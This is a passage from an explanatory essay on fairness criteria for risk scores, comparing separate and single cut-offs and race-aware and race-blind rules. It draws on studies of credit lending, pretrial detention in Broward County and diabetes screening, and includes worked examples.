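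Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show how badly the adjustment can fail when the model gives only a yes or no. In their example, half of the people have the outcome, membership in one of two groups matches it 90% of the time, and a single feature matches it 80% of the time. The most accurate rule uses group alone and is wrong about 10% of people. Because this rule gives everyone in a group the same prediction, a later adjustment can equalise the rates only by giving both groups the same chance of approval, which is no more accurate than tossing a coin. A rule that used the feature alone would have satisfied equalized odds with 20% errors.

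This is consistent with the optimality result, because a full probability score would have kept the information in the feature. But Woodworth and colleagues find the same failure with probability estimates when the designer limits the size or number of the model's weights, as designers often do to avoid overfitting. They conclude that fairness has to be part of training. Their procedure trains a model under an approximate version of the constraint, then uses fresh data to correct the remaining violation. They also prove that finding the best fair yes-or-no rule is computationally intractable in general, so they propose a weaker condition that is easier to work with.

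Exactly equal true positive rates are not a realistic target. Woodworth and colleagues point out that if one group's records include two people who repaid and the other's include three, the first group's rate can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1. Larger samples make close matches possible, but a match in past records does not guarantee one among new applicants.

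The records may also be wrong about race. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) study what happens if the lender sets its probabilities using faulty group labels but knows each new applicant's true group. The adjustment never widens the gaps in error rates if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, labelling mistakes must be unrelated to the model's predictions. Second, the shares of wrong labels in the two groups must add up to no more than 100%, with neither group entirely mislabelled. Guessing race from surnames, for example, might meet the first condition if the model predicts repayment from income. If either condition fails, the adjustment can widen the gaps.

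### The credit study

Hardt and colleagues tested their criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, which came from the credit bureau TransUnion and used a scale from 300 to 850. The data covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people. They counted someone as in default if the person fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months.

They imagined a lender that breaks even on loans to people with an 82% chance of avoiding default. This corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. The lender loses about 4.6 times (82/18) as much by lending to a defaulter as by turning away a non-defaulter, close to the ratio of four in the fictional example. They then compared five rules.

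| Rule | How it sets the cut-offs | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each group, the score at which 82% do not default | 100% |
| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% do not default overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
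| Demographic parity | The same share of each group qualifies | 69.8% |

Under the first two rules, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Equal opportunity eliminated it at a cost of 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost far more than equal opportunity because the scores predicted default best among white people, and the lender could no longer use that extra accuracy. Under equalized odds, the lender was also more cautious, which made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

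The profit figures are hypothetical because they count default on any account, which is much more common than default on the new loan. Hardt and colleagues put the new-loan default rate at about 2% for someone at the 620 cut-off. They used the broader outcome because it shows the differences between the criteria more clearly. The ranking of the rules is therefore more informative than the profit percentages.

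The most profitable rule in the table also has separate cut-offs, because people with the same score default at different rates in different groups. A group that defaults more often than its scores suggest faces a higher cut-off. Equal opportunity instead sets the cut-offs so that the same share of each group's repayers reaches them. In the credit study, each group's equal opportunity cut-off lay between the most profitable one and the one for demographic parity. For a group with low scores, such as Black borrowers in these data, it is lower than the cut-off the lender would choose.

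The two kinds of separate rule can thus have opposite effects. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited a large US online lender, using all the information that went into its underwriting model. Judging by the return on its loans, the lender's algorithm systematically favoured Black borrowers and men. Adding race and sex to the risk model would correct this error, which would raise the estimated risk for Black borrowers. A lender that was merely allowed to use race might therefore treat Black applicants worse. Achieving the opposite effect would take a requirement to equalise true positive rates.

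### What newer data show

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with US credit records from 2000 to 2021. The records did not include race, so the researchers compared people in poorer neighbourhoods, where the median income was below 80% of the surrounding area's, with everyone else. Their lender, like the fictional one, lost four times as much on a default as it gained on a repaid loan.

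With one cut-off and a modern model built from many decision trees, the lender approved 91% of applicants who would repay in better-off neighbourhoods and 85% in poorer ones. Lowering the cut-off for poorer neighbourhoods until the rates matched reduced profit by only about 0.6%, probably in part because the gap was only six points. Switching from an older type of model to the modern one raised profit by about 1%, so a lender that made both changes earned more overall. The journal version, *One threshold doesn't fit all* (2025), reaches the same conclusion.

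Under the policy, the share of people in poorer neighbourhoods who would get a loan and default on it rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. Meursault and colleagues count these people as harmed, because a default brings financial trouble and makes later borrowing harder, but they find that many more people gained a loan they could repay.

This harm is a reason to care about false positives too. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, recommend equalized odds for lending because a wrongful refusal denies an applicant an opportunity and a wrongful approval leaves the borrower in debt. They compared a range of methods on seven credit datasets and found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost. Methods that build the fairness constraint into training achieved the best balance between profit and fairness, which is consistent with the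 warning from Woodworth and colleagues. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) agrees with Hardt and colleagues that demographic parity generally costs more than equal opportunity. However, every model in that comparison lost money, so the results are little guide to what a viable lender would pay.

Better prediction should make equal opportunity easier to achieve, since a perfect predictor satisfies it automatically. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that a machine learning model predicted default more accurately than a widely used US credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor-quality data better. But accuracy can rise for every group and still leave a gap between them. In the data of Meursault and colleagues, the modern model was more accurate than the older one in both better-off and worse-off neighbourhoods, but it was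 still more accurate in the better-off ones.

### Two ways to close the same gap

Suppose the fictional lender, whose single cut-off brings in $35,000, now has to give both groups the same true positive rate.

The lender could raise B's true positive rate from 35% to 65% by approving 153 more applicants from B who would repay. The best remaining applicants are in the 60% band, and the lender would have to approve about 85% of them, or 254 people, of whom 102 would default. These loans would lose $100 each on average, reducing profit to about $9,600.

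The lender could instead lower A's true positive rate from 65% to 35%. It would refuse about 46% of A's top band, or 229 people, of whom 206 would have repaid. It would give up an expected $50 on each refusal, leaving a profit of about $23,500.

| Policy | Loans in A | Loans in B | True positive rates (A, B) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 80% | 500 | 200 | 65%, 35% | $35,000 |
| Approve more people in B | 500 | 454 | 65%, 65% | $9,600 |
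| Refuse more people in A | 271 | 200 | 35%, 35% | $23,500 |

Closing one percentage point of the gap costs the lender about $850 if it approves more people in B and about $380 if it refuses more in A. No mixture of the two is more profitable than only refusing more people in A. A lender that followed Hardt and colleagues' procedure exactly would therefore turn away 206 repayers in A and approve no additional applicants in B. Repayers in B would still bear the burden of uncertainty, and some repayers in A would now bear it too.

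The result is extreme because the example has only three bands. With a finer score, the lender would lose almost nothing by approving a few people just below the cut-off in B, or by rejecting a few just above it in A. The lender then usually loses least by moving both cut-offs, as in the credit study.

### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers call it levelling down when someone achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that common fairness methods do this by default. A criterion such as equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates but does not set their level. Designers usually pick the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these decisions.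 The method therefore turns uncertain refusals into approvals in one group and uncertain approvals into refusals in the other.

Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can lower the threshold for labelling Black patients high-risk. This catches more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans, and the hospital may decide that there are too many false alarms before the gap closes. It can then close the rest of the gap only by relabelling some white patients from high to low risk, which leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and helps no Black patients.

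Mittelstadt and colleagues ran introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on public datasets. Both toolkits narrowed the gap between men and women by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. They admit that these results do not show whether the reductions were avoidable. Researchers tend to report only the gap, which hides whether it narrowed because one group's rate rose or because the other's fell. Earlier research that they cite found that most fairness methods in image recognition improved equal opportunity by lowering every group's average true positive rate.

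The moral objection to levelling down rests on the idea that a change cannot be an improvement if it is better for nobody. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, can reply that the change is better in one respect. But most egalitarians also care how well people fare. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that levelling down can express contempt. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Neither Black nor white residents could then use the pools, but the city had still refused to let them swim together.

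Defenders of equal true positive rates can answer that lowering one group's rate sometimes makes it possible to raise the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for scarce goods. If a college spends far more on men's sports than on women's and cannot afford to match the higher figure, it has to take some money from men's sports to equalise spending. Loans are scarce in the same way if the lender has a fixed amount of capital. Suppose the fictional lender can make only 700 loans, as many as it makes now. It could equalise the rates at 49% by moving 121 loans from A to B, so people in B would gain the loans that people in A lost. A hospital's accurate cancer predictions are not scarce in this way, because catching a white patient's tumour need not leave fewer accurate predictions for Black patients.

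Levelling down can also serve as a protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as a temporary step towards extending the right. A lender that quietly refuses 206 good applicants does not seem to be making this kind of protest.

A more practical answer is to keep the criterion but forbid meeting it by lowering any group's true positive rate. Meursault and colleagues did this by leaving the cut-off for better-off neighbourhoods unchanged and lowering only the other one. For the fictional lender, this rule leaves only the remedy that costs $25,400.

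Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace the requirement of equal rates with a floor that every group's rate must reach. If the floor were 50%, the fictional lender would approve another 125 people in B, 75 of whom would repay, and would leave its decisions about A unchanged. Its profit would be $22,500, about $1,000 less than if it had levelled down. The rates would be 65% in A and 50% in B, so the lender would still fail the equal opportunity criterion, but B would be better off than under the cheapest policy that passes. Anyone who supports the criterion because it helps B's repayers therefore has reason to prefer the floor. Someone who thinks the gap itself is an injustice does not, and also has to justify preferring one way of closing it, lowering A's rate or raising B's, over the other.

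Other constraints can have similar side effects. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, works out the best decision rules under various fairness requirements and finds that these rules sometimes leave some subgroups significantly worse off. A regulator who looked only at the gap between two groups would miss this.

Requiring equal rates may also be too weak. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, points out that a wrongful refusal hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. He proposes equalising the expected harm instead of the rate. If a refusal did twice as much harm to a repayer in B as to one in A, the lender would have to refuse repayers in B half as often. A's repayers are now refused 35% of the time, so the rate for B would have to be about 17%, well below what equal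 opportunity requires. The lender would need to estimate the harm of each refusal. Ramnarayan suggests basing the estimate on income, which would direct the extra help to poor applicants in every group.

Under each of these remedies, some refused applicants in A can complain that the lender violated the same-standard norm. If the lender raises B's rate to 65%, it lends to 254 people in B with a 60% chance of repaying and refuses all 300 people in A with the same chance. If it lowers A's rate instead, it refuses 229 people in A with a 90% chance of repaying and approves everyone in B with that chance.

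## The case for one cut-off applied to accurate risk estimates

Someone who thinks the refused applicants in A are right to complain can still let the lender use race, but only to make more accurate estimates of each applicant's chance of repaying. The lender must then apply the same cut-off to everybody. Supporters of this view accept that true positive rates will usually differ between groups, and argue that equalising error rates can do more harm than people realise.

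### Why a single cut-off does best

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, work through the argument for pretrial release, where a court decides whether to jail a defendant until trial. Let Y be 1 if the defendant would commit a violent crime after release and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if the court detains the defendant and 0 if it does not. The cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes, is c. If c is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime on average. The utility of a decision rule is

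utility = E[Y × D] − c × E[D]

where E is the average over all defendants. The first term counts the violent crimes that detention prevents and the second counts its costs. The court does not know Y, but it can estimate each defendant's risk, p, from the facts it has. Replacing Y with p gives

utility = E[D × (p − c)]

Each detained defendant therefore adds p − c to the total. This is positive if p is above c and negative if it is below, so the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c and releases everyone else. A defendant's race may affect the estimate of p, but c is the same for everybody, so the cut-off is too. The fictional lender's 80% cut-off follows from the same reasoning. If the court has a fixed number of jail places, it prevents the most crime by filling them with the highest-risk defendants, which again means one cut-off.

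The formula treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. Detaining the only carer of young children, for example, does more harm than detaining someone without children, which would justify a higher cut-off for the carer.

A court that detains 30% of defendants and must satisfy demographic parity does best to detain the riskiest 30% of each group. If a larger share of one group is high-risk, its riskiest 30% begins at a higher level of risk, so the two groups need different cut-offs.

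Equal false positive rates also lead to a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a rule with equal false positive rates detains some defendants with a 10% risk while releasing others in the same group with a 40% risk. The court could release two of the lower-risk defendants and detain three of the higher-risk ones. On average, 1.8 of the people in each set would not have committed a violent crime, so the false positive rate stays the same. The swap detains one more person and prevents one more violent crime on average, which is an improvement whenever c is below 1. The court can keep making such swaps until everyone it detains in a group is riskier than everyone it releases. Each group then has its own cut-off, set where the false positive rates match, and these cut-offs would coincide only by chance.

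### What equal rates would cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated these effects with records that ProPublica collected in Broward County, Florida. Their sample was 3,377 Black and white defendants who had either been arrested for a violent crime within two years of their COMPAS assessment or spent at least two years out of custody without such an arrest.

The researchers fitted their own risk model to all the available features except race. It ranked a randomly chosen violent reoffender above a randomly chosen other defendant 75% of the time, compared with 73% for COMPAS. Adding race to the model did not improve this figure.

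For each criterion, they then looked for the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. They compared the results with those of a single cut-off that also detained 30%.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
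| Detain the same share of each group (demographic parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detain the same share of each group among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Because the number of detainees is fixed, a court that detains a lower-risk defendant must release a higher-risk one instead. This harms both victims of violence and the lower-risk people who go to jail.

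But the single cut-off also has a serious drawback. It detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of those who were Black and 14% of those who were white, so Black defendants in this group were more than twice as likely to be detained.

The utility function gives this gap no weight, so the theorem does not show whether closing it would justify 7% more violent crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the choice difficult and say it is unclear which course is best in any given situation. They add that a court can reduce wrongful detention in every group while keeping one cut-off, by collecting better data, raising the cut-off, or replacing jail with community supervision, which does less harm to people the court misjudges.

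### Different error rates under the same cut-off

A group's false positive rate depends on how risk is distributed across the whole group as well as on the cut-off, so a gap of 32% to 14% does not by itself show that the court held Black defendants to a harsher standard. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. The court's treatment of marginal defendants, those right at the cut-off, shows what standard it applies, but an error rate is an average that includes many people far from the cut-off.

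For example, suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50%. Everyone in group C has a 40% risk. In group D, half have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk. The average risk is 40% in both groups, but the court detains nobody in C and half of D, including a third of the people in D who would not reoffend, even though it applies the same cut-off to both groups.

Economists first met this problem when studying discrimination by people. A researcher cannot see what level of suspicion leads an official to act, so she has to infer it from statistics such as error rates, which may mislead. An auditor of an algorithm can read the cut-off directly, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues find it odd that fairness criteria for algorithms still focus on averages such as error rates. Reading the cut-off is not enough to rule out discrimination, though, because a dishonest designer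 can build scores that are calibrated but still discriminate.

Gaps in error rates are more informative when there is no reason to expect the task to be harder for one group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of speech recognition systems that made twice as many errors transcribing Black speakers as white speakers. The likely cause was a shortage of recordings of Black speakers in the training data, which developers can fix. In risk prediction, by contrast, error rates can differ because groups differ in how common the outcome is and in how widely individual risks are spread.

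### Why no score can satisfy everyone

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why even a better score usually cannot both be calibrated within groups and have equal error rates across them. She starts with the positive predictive value, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, defended the tool against ProPublica by showing that this share was about the same for Black and white defendants.

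Let b be a group's base rate and v its positive predictive value. The rule correctly rates a share b × (true positive rate) of the group as high-risk and wrongly rates a share (1 − b) × (false positive rate) as high-risk. By the definition of v, there are (1 − v)/v wrong ratings for each correct one. It follows that

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × true positive rate

If v is the same in two groups but b differs, the true and false positive rates cannot both be equal. In the Broward data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, counting all crimes. The factor b/(1 − b) is then 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. A tool with the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups would therefore have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white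 defendants.

She also shows that if a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the resulting average gap between Black and white defendants who would not reoffend is that amount multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If the rating adds ten months and the false positive rates are 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve two months longer on average than their white counterparts.

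Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

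A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who have the outcome and y the average score of people who do not, both the same in every group. Calibration means that a group's average score equals its base rate b, so

b = b × x + (1 − b) × y, which is the same as b × (1 − x + y) = y

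Two different base rates can both satisfy this equation only if x is 1 and y is 0. Prediction must then be perfect, with everyone who has the outcome scoring 100% and everyone else scoring 0%.

The fictional lender's calibrated score fails the two conditions on averages. Repayers have an average score of 77% in A and 62% in B, while defaulters average 51% and 40%. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions even approximately only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The result also applies to human decision makers, since it does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores.

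In practice, the conflict persists even when base rates are equal. The theorem then allows a score to meet all three conditions, for example by rating everyone the same, but identical ratings are useless for deciding whom to detain. Groups C and D above had equal base rates and accurate scores, but their error rates still differed.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Supporters of a single cut-off keep calibration because, without it, the same cut-off on the score would correspond to different levels of risk in different groups.

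A single cut-off does not guarantee equal positive predictive values either. If the fictional lender set a shared cut-off of 50%, 79% of its borrowers in A would repay but only 72% in B. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, prove that a decision maker who has to equalise these shares does best with a separate cut-off for each group. Sometimes the best rule for one group selects the people below its cut-off rather than those above it. Suppose the lender had to lower the share of its borrowers in A who repay to 60%. Approving everyone in A would only lower it to 69%, so the lender would have to turn away some of the applicants most likely to repay. A court or lender that adopted Northpointe's criterion as a strict requirement could therefore end up with stranger rules than one that followed ProPublica's.

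### Where race improves the estimate

Adding race did not make the Broward model more accurate, so there was no reason to use it. Race does improve estimates of diabetes risk. Early diagnosis lets patients manage the disease, but screening takes time and money, so doctors recommend it only for people at some risk. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues assume that patients can expect to benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%. They used data on 18,000 people aged 18 to 70 from a US national health survey to fit two models. One estimated the risk of diabetes from age and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. The other also used race and ethnicity.

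The race-blind model underestimates diabetes risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for white patients. It gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15%, below the 1.5% cut-off for screening, but the true rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. It gives a 40-year-old white patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, though only 1.3% of similar white patients have diabetes. As a result, it leaves nearly 14% of Asian patients unscreened although they could expect to benefit, and screens about 9% of white patients although they could expect to be worse off for it. The race-aware model corrects these systematic errors while keeping the same cut-off for everyone.

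Equalising screening rates would do a different kind of harm. With the race-aware model, the single cut-off selects 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients for screening. To screen 85% of each group, the clinic would have to raise the cut-off to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for white patients.

The equal opportunity criterion has much the same effect. At the 1.5% cut-off, the clinic misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. It could miss 0.7% of both with cut-offs of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2.4% risk would then go without a test that a white patient with a 1% risk received. The clinic could avoid that by lowering only the white cut-off, but it would still be screening white patients who could expect to be worse off for it. Equal true positive rates helped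 the group that defaulted more often in the credit studies, but here they would disadvantage a minority group because the disease is more common in it.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues' condition suggests that the models' other inputs explain why race improves the diabetes estimates but not the Broward estimates. The Broward model already had each defendant's age, sex, number of prior convictions and COMPAS score, while the diabetes model had only age and BMI. With more medical information, race might add less to the diabetes estimates too. Group membership can also matter in criminal justice. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report that risk tools that ignore sex tend to overestimate women's risk of reoffending, so a court using them may jail women who are much less dangerous than their scores suggest.

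On this view, whether to use race is largely an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, however, that race-aware medical scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races, and that this harm might outweigh the benefit of better screening decisions.

### Giving equity a place in the utility

The theorem holds because the formula counts a crime prevented, or a loan repaid, the same whoever is involved. Someone who cares about equality between groups can change the formula. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, do this for a public body that can admit only a limited number of people to a programme. They give each group a weight and define

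welfare = the sum, over everyone admitted, of (the group's weight × the person's chance of a good outcome)

The body does best by multiplying each applicant's chance of a good outcome by the weight given to their group, then admitting applicants from the highest score down until the places run out. If group B has a greater weight than group A, applicants from B can get in with a lower chance of a good outcome. The best rule therefore has separate cut-offs for the two groups, even though nobody has required equal rates of any kind.

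Suppose a public bank has money for 700 loans to groups A and B. If it wants as many loans as possible to be repaid, it lends to applicants in both groups with a 90% chance of repaying, and 630 borrowers repay. If it values a repaid loan in B at more than 1.5 repaid loans in A, it lends to B's applicants with a 60% chance before anyone in A. It then makes 500 loans in B and 200 in A, and 540 borrowers repay. Stating the weight makes the bank's values explicit, so people can argue about whether lending more to B justifies 90 fewer repaid loans. Requiring equal true positive rates also implies a judgement of this kind but does not state it.

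Rambachan and colleagues still agree with supporters of a single cut-off that predictions should be as accurate as possible. They argue that a public body that cares about equity should include race in its predictions if that makes them more accurate, because discarding information makes it harder to find the best candidates within each group. Its concern for equity affects only where it sets the cut-offs. This conclusion assumes that the decision-maker shares society's goals, which a private lender may not.

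This reply will not persuade someone who believes in the same-standard norm. She objects to separate cut-offs because they treat two equally risky people differently, and they do so whatever weights are chosen. The theorem and the norm are therefore different reasons for a single cut-off. A public body that gives group B extra weight rejects the theorem's assumption, but it still has to justify refusing an applicant from group A when it would accept an equally risky one from group B.

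### When one person's gain is another's loss

Equity weights make less sense in diabetes screening than in decisions where groups compete for a limited resource. The same patient bears the burden of the test and gets the benefit, and the United States could afford to screen every adult if that were medically advisable. Moving a group's cut-off away from 1.5% therefore hurts members of that group without freeing up anything that another group needs.

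Chohlas-Wood and colleagues contrast this with a programme of free rides to court. People who miss a court date may go to jail, and many say they missed theirs because they lacked transport. In their simulation, 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates, a ride costs $5 a mile, and the programme has $10,000. The Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, as they do in Boston, so their rides cost more.

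The programme gets the most people to court by giving about 30% of rides to Black residents, which produces 730 additional appearances. Giving them half the rides, which is their proportionate share, produces 710. That is 20 fewer appearances, and some of the people who miss court as a result may go to jail.

When the researchers gave 144 Americans a choice of this kind, the most common answer was to match the make-up of the population. Only 19% chose the policy that would keep the most people out of jail. The survey was small, and people might answer differently if matching the population meant giving up more than 20 appearances in 730. But the result suggests that many people do not want a public programme to maximise a total regardless of who benefits.

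Pretrial detention is more like the rides than the screening. The person in jail bears most of the harm and other people get the protection, so it matters how that harm is distributed across groups. Corbett-Davies and colleagues themselves mention another kind of case where a single cut-off may be wrong. A university may want the best class as a whole, including a variety of perspectives, and the applicants with the highest individual scores may not make up that class.

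### Fairness and accuracy frontiers

Even when people disagree about how much equality is worth, a researcher can identify options nobody should choose. To do this, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe each algorithm by its error in each of two groups. One algorithm beats another if it has no greater error in either group and no greater gap between them, and is strictly better on at least one of these measures. The unbeaten algorithms form the fairness-accuracy frontier. Someone who wants the fewest total errors and someone who mainly wants a small gap will choose different points on it.

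The shape of the frontier depends on the information available. Inputs are group-balanced if each group's best algorithm makes fewer errors for that group than for the other. They are group-skewed if one group has fewer errors even under the other group's best algorithm. This can happen when a hospital keeps more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the version published in the Journal of Political Economy, states that making predictions worse for both groups to narrow the gap is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means only that someone who cares enough about the gap could reasonably choose to do this. Someone who cares only about how well each group fares would still refuse.

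If the algorithm can use race, the designer can set each group's error independently. Liang and colleagues prove that every point on the frontier then gives the worse-off group the lowest error the data allow. Access to race therefore reduces that group's error whatever the designer's view of fairness, which supports race-aware scores. Any remaining gap in error can be narrowed only by making predictions worse for the better-off group, so a designer who defines fairness as equal total error has to decide how much of this levelling down to accept.

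Equal opportunity is a different case because it concerns only people who have the outcome, whereas accuracy concerns everyone. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, extend the frontier to such cases by measuring accuracy and fairness separately. They also address a weakness of studies like the one in Broward County. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases him, and a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her. Estimates based on people who were released or given loans may be wrong about everyone else.

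When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means demographic parity, Liu and colleagues can sometimes show that a yes-or-no rule already in use is off the accuracy-fairness frontier, whatever the missing outcomes are. They can then construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. A court using such a rule could improve it without first settling the argument about equality.

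Limited data also make it hard to reach a chosen point on the frontier. Fallah and colleagues describe a designer who puts a weight on each group's error. If 90% of people belong to one group, a weight of 0.9 on that group's error counts every person equally, while a weight of 0.5 counts the two groups equally. When a small sample shifts errors from one group to the other, the designer in effect applies weights she did not choose.

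In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) look for the best compromises between a decision maker's utility and a broad range of fairness measures, allowing any decision rule, including rules that use race. They prove that every best compromise applies a cut-off to each group's estimated probabilities. When fairness has no weight, the cut-off is the same for every group. As fairness gains weight, the groups' cut-offs generally move apart.

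The best rule can also reverse the usual order of selection, as it can when positive predictive values must be equal. In one simulated case, a positive decision helps people who have the outcome and harms those who do not, as a treatment with severe side effects might. Over much of the frontier, the best rule selects the people in one group who are least likely to benefit. Few doctors would defend this to a patient, even though it narrows the gap in average benefit between the groups.

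Wilms and Heitz also tested an algorithm that predicted from census data who earned more than $50,000 a year, without access to the sensitive trait. When it had to narrow the gap between the groups' selection rates, it came close to applying a different cut-off to each group, apparently by using other features that correlated with the trait. They call this a single anecdotal observation but expect the result to hold more widely.

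## The case for one rule that is blind to race

A single cut-off gives people with the same score the same recommendation. But if the score uses race, two people with otherwise identical files can have different scores. So supporters of a race-blind rule want to keep race out of the score as well as the cut-off, at least where the recommendation is to refuse a loan or keep someone in jail.

### Paying for what other people did

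Suppose two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history ask the fictional lender for a loan. One belongs to group A, where 90% of people with such a file repay, and the other to group B, where 50% do. With a race-aware score, the lender approves the first and refuses the second. The refused applicant differs only in her race and in how other people of that race have behaved, neither of which she can control. If she is among the half who would repay, she loses the loan because strangers defaulted. On this view, the lender is not entitled to refuse her because of the statistic, even if it is accurate and ignoring it would lose the lender money.

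Both sides can claim to treat people alike when they are alike in every relevant respect, but they disagree about which facts are relevant. Supporters of race-aware scores count any fact that improves the prediction. Supporters of a race-blind rule require a fact to concern the person's own conduct or circumstances, and they exclude race however well it predicts.

Eric Holder made a similar argument about sentencing in 2014, when he was US attorney general. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) quotes a speech in which he said that sentences must rest on the facts, the law, the actual crime and the defendant's own history. He objected to scores that use "static factors and immutable characteristics", in which he included education, social background and neighbourhood. The paper also quotes the legal scholar Sonja Starr, who calls the use of demographic traits in risk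 scores "overt discrimination".

Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil give a more exact account of the wrong, which Purves and Davis discuss in *Should Algorithms that Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?* (2023). The account concerns the use of profile evidence in criminal trials, meaning evidence that people of the defendant's kind often commit the crime in question. Admitting such evidence exposes innocent people who fit the profile to a higher risk of wrongful conviction than other innocent people. This is unfair even if the profile is accurate, because the innocent people who fit it did nothing to deserve the extra risk.

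Some defenders of race-blind rules worry about Black defendants, while others worry about white applicants. Somin and Wilcox (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination In Public Contracting*, call for "genuinely race-neutral programs" in place of preferences for minority-owned firms. They work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a US organisation that opposes racial preferences. But Starr also objects that scores based on demographics concentrate punishment on people who already bear most of it.

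These objections support a race-blind rule to different degrees. If classifying people by race is wrong in itself, separate rules are wrong whichever group they help. But if what is wrong is keeping a disadvantaged group down, as the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued in 1976, a lower cut-off that helps this group may not be wrong.

Defenders of the first view have to explain why race differs from other facts that lenders use. A lender who refuses someone because of a short credit history is also judging that person by the defaults of strangers. Defenders can reply that people can lengthen their credit history but not change their race, and that officials have used race to exclude people for centuries. The first reply also counts against using age. Holder's version also excludes neighbourhood and education, which leaves a designer with much less to predict with.

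A race-blind score also judges people by what others did, but those others come from every race. PATTERN is a tool that the US Department of Justice uses to help decide which federal prisoners can qualify for early release. Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022) reports that, relative to white prisoners, it overpredicted reoffending by 7% to 8% for Asian men and underpredicted it by 12% to 15% for Native American men. An Asian prisoner whose score is too high for this reason is rated a higher risk because of how people of other races behaved. A supporter of blindness can correctly answer that nobody singled him out by race, though that may not satisfy him.

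### Does it matter where race enters?

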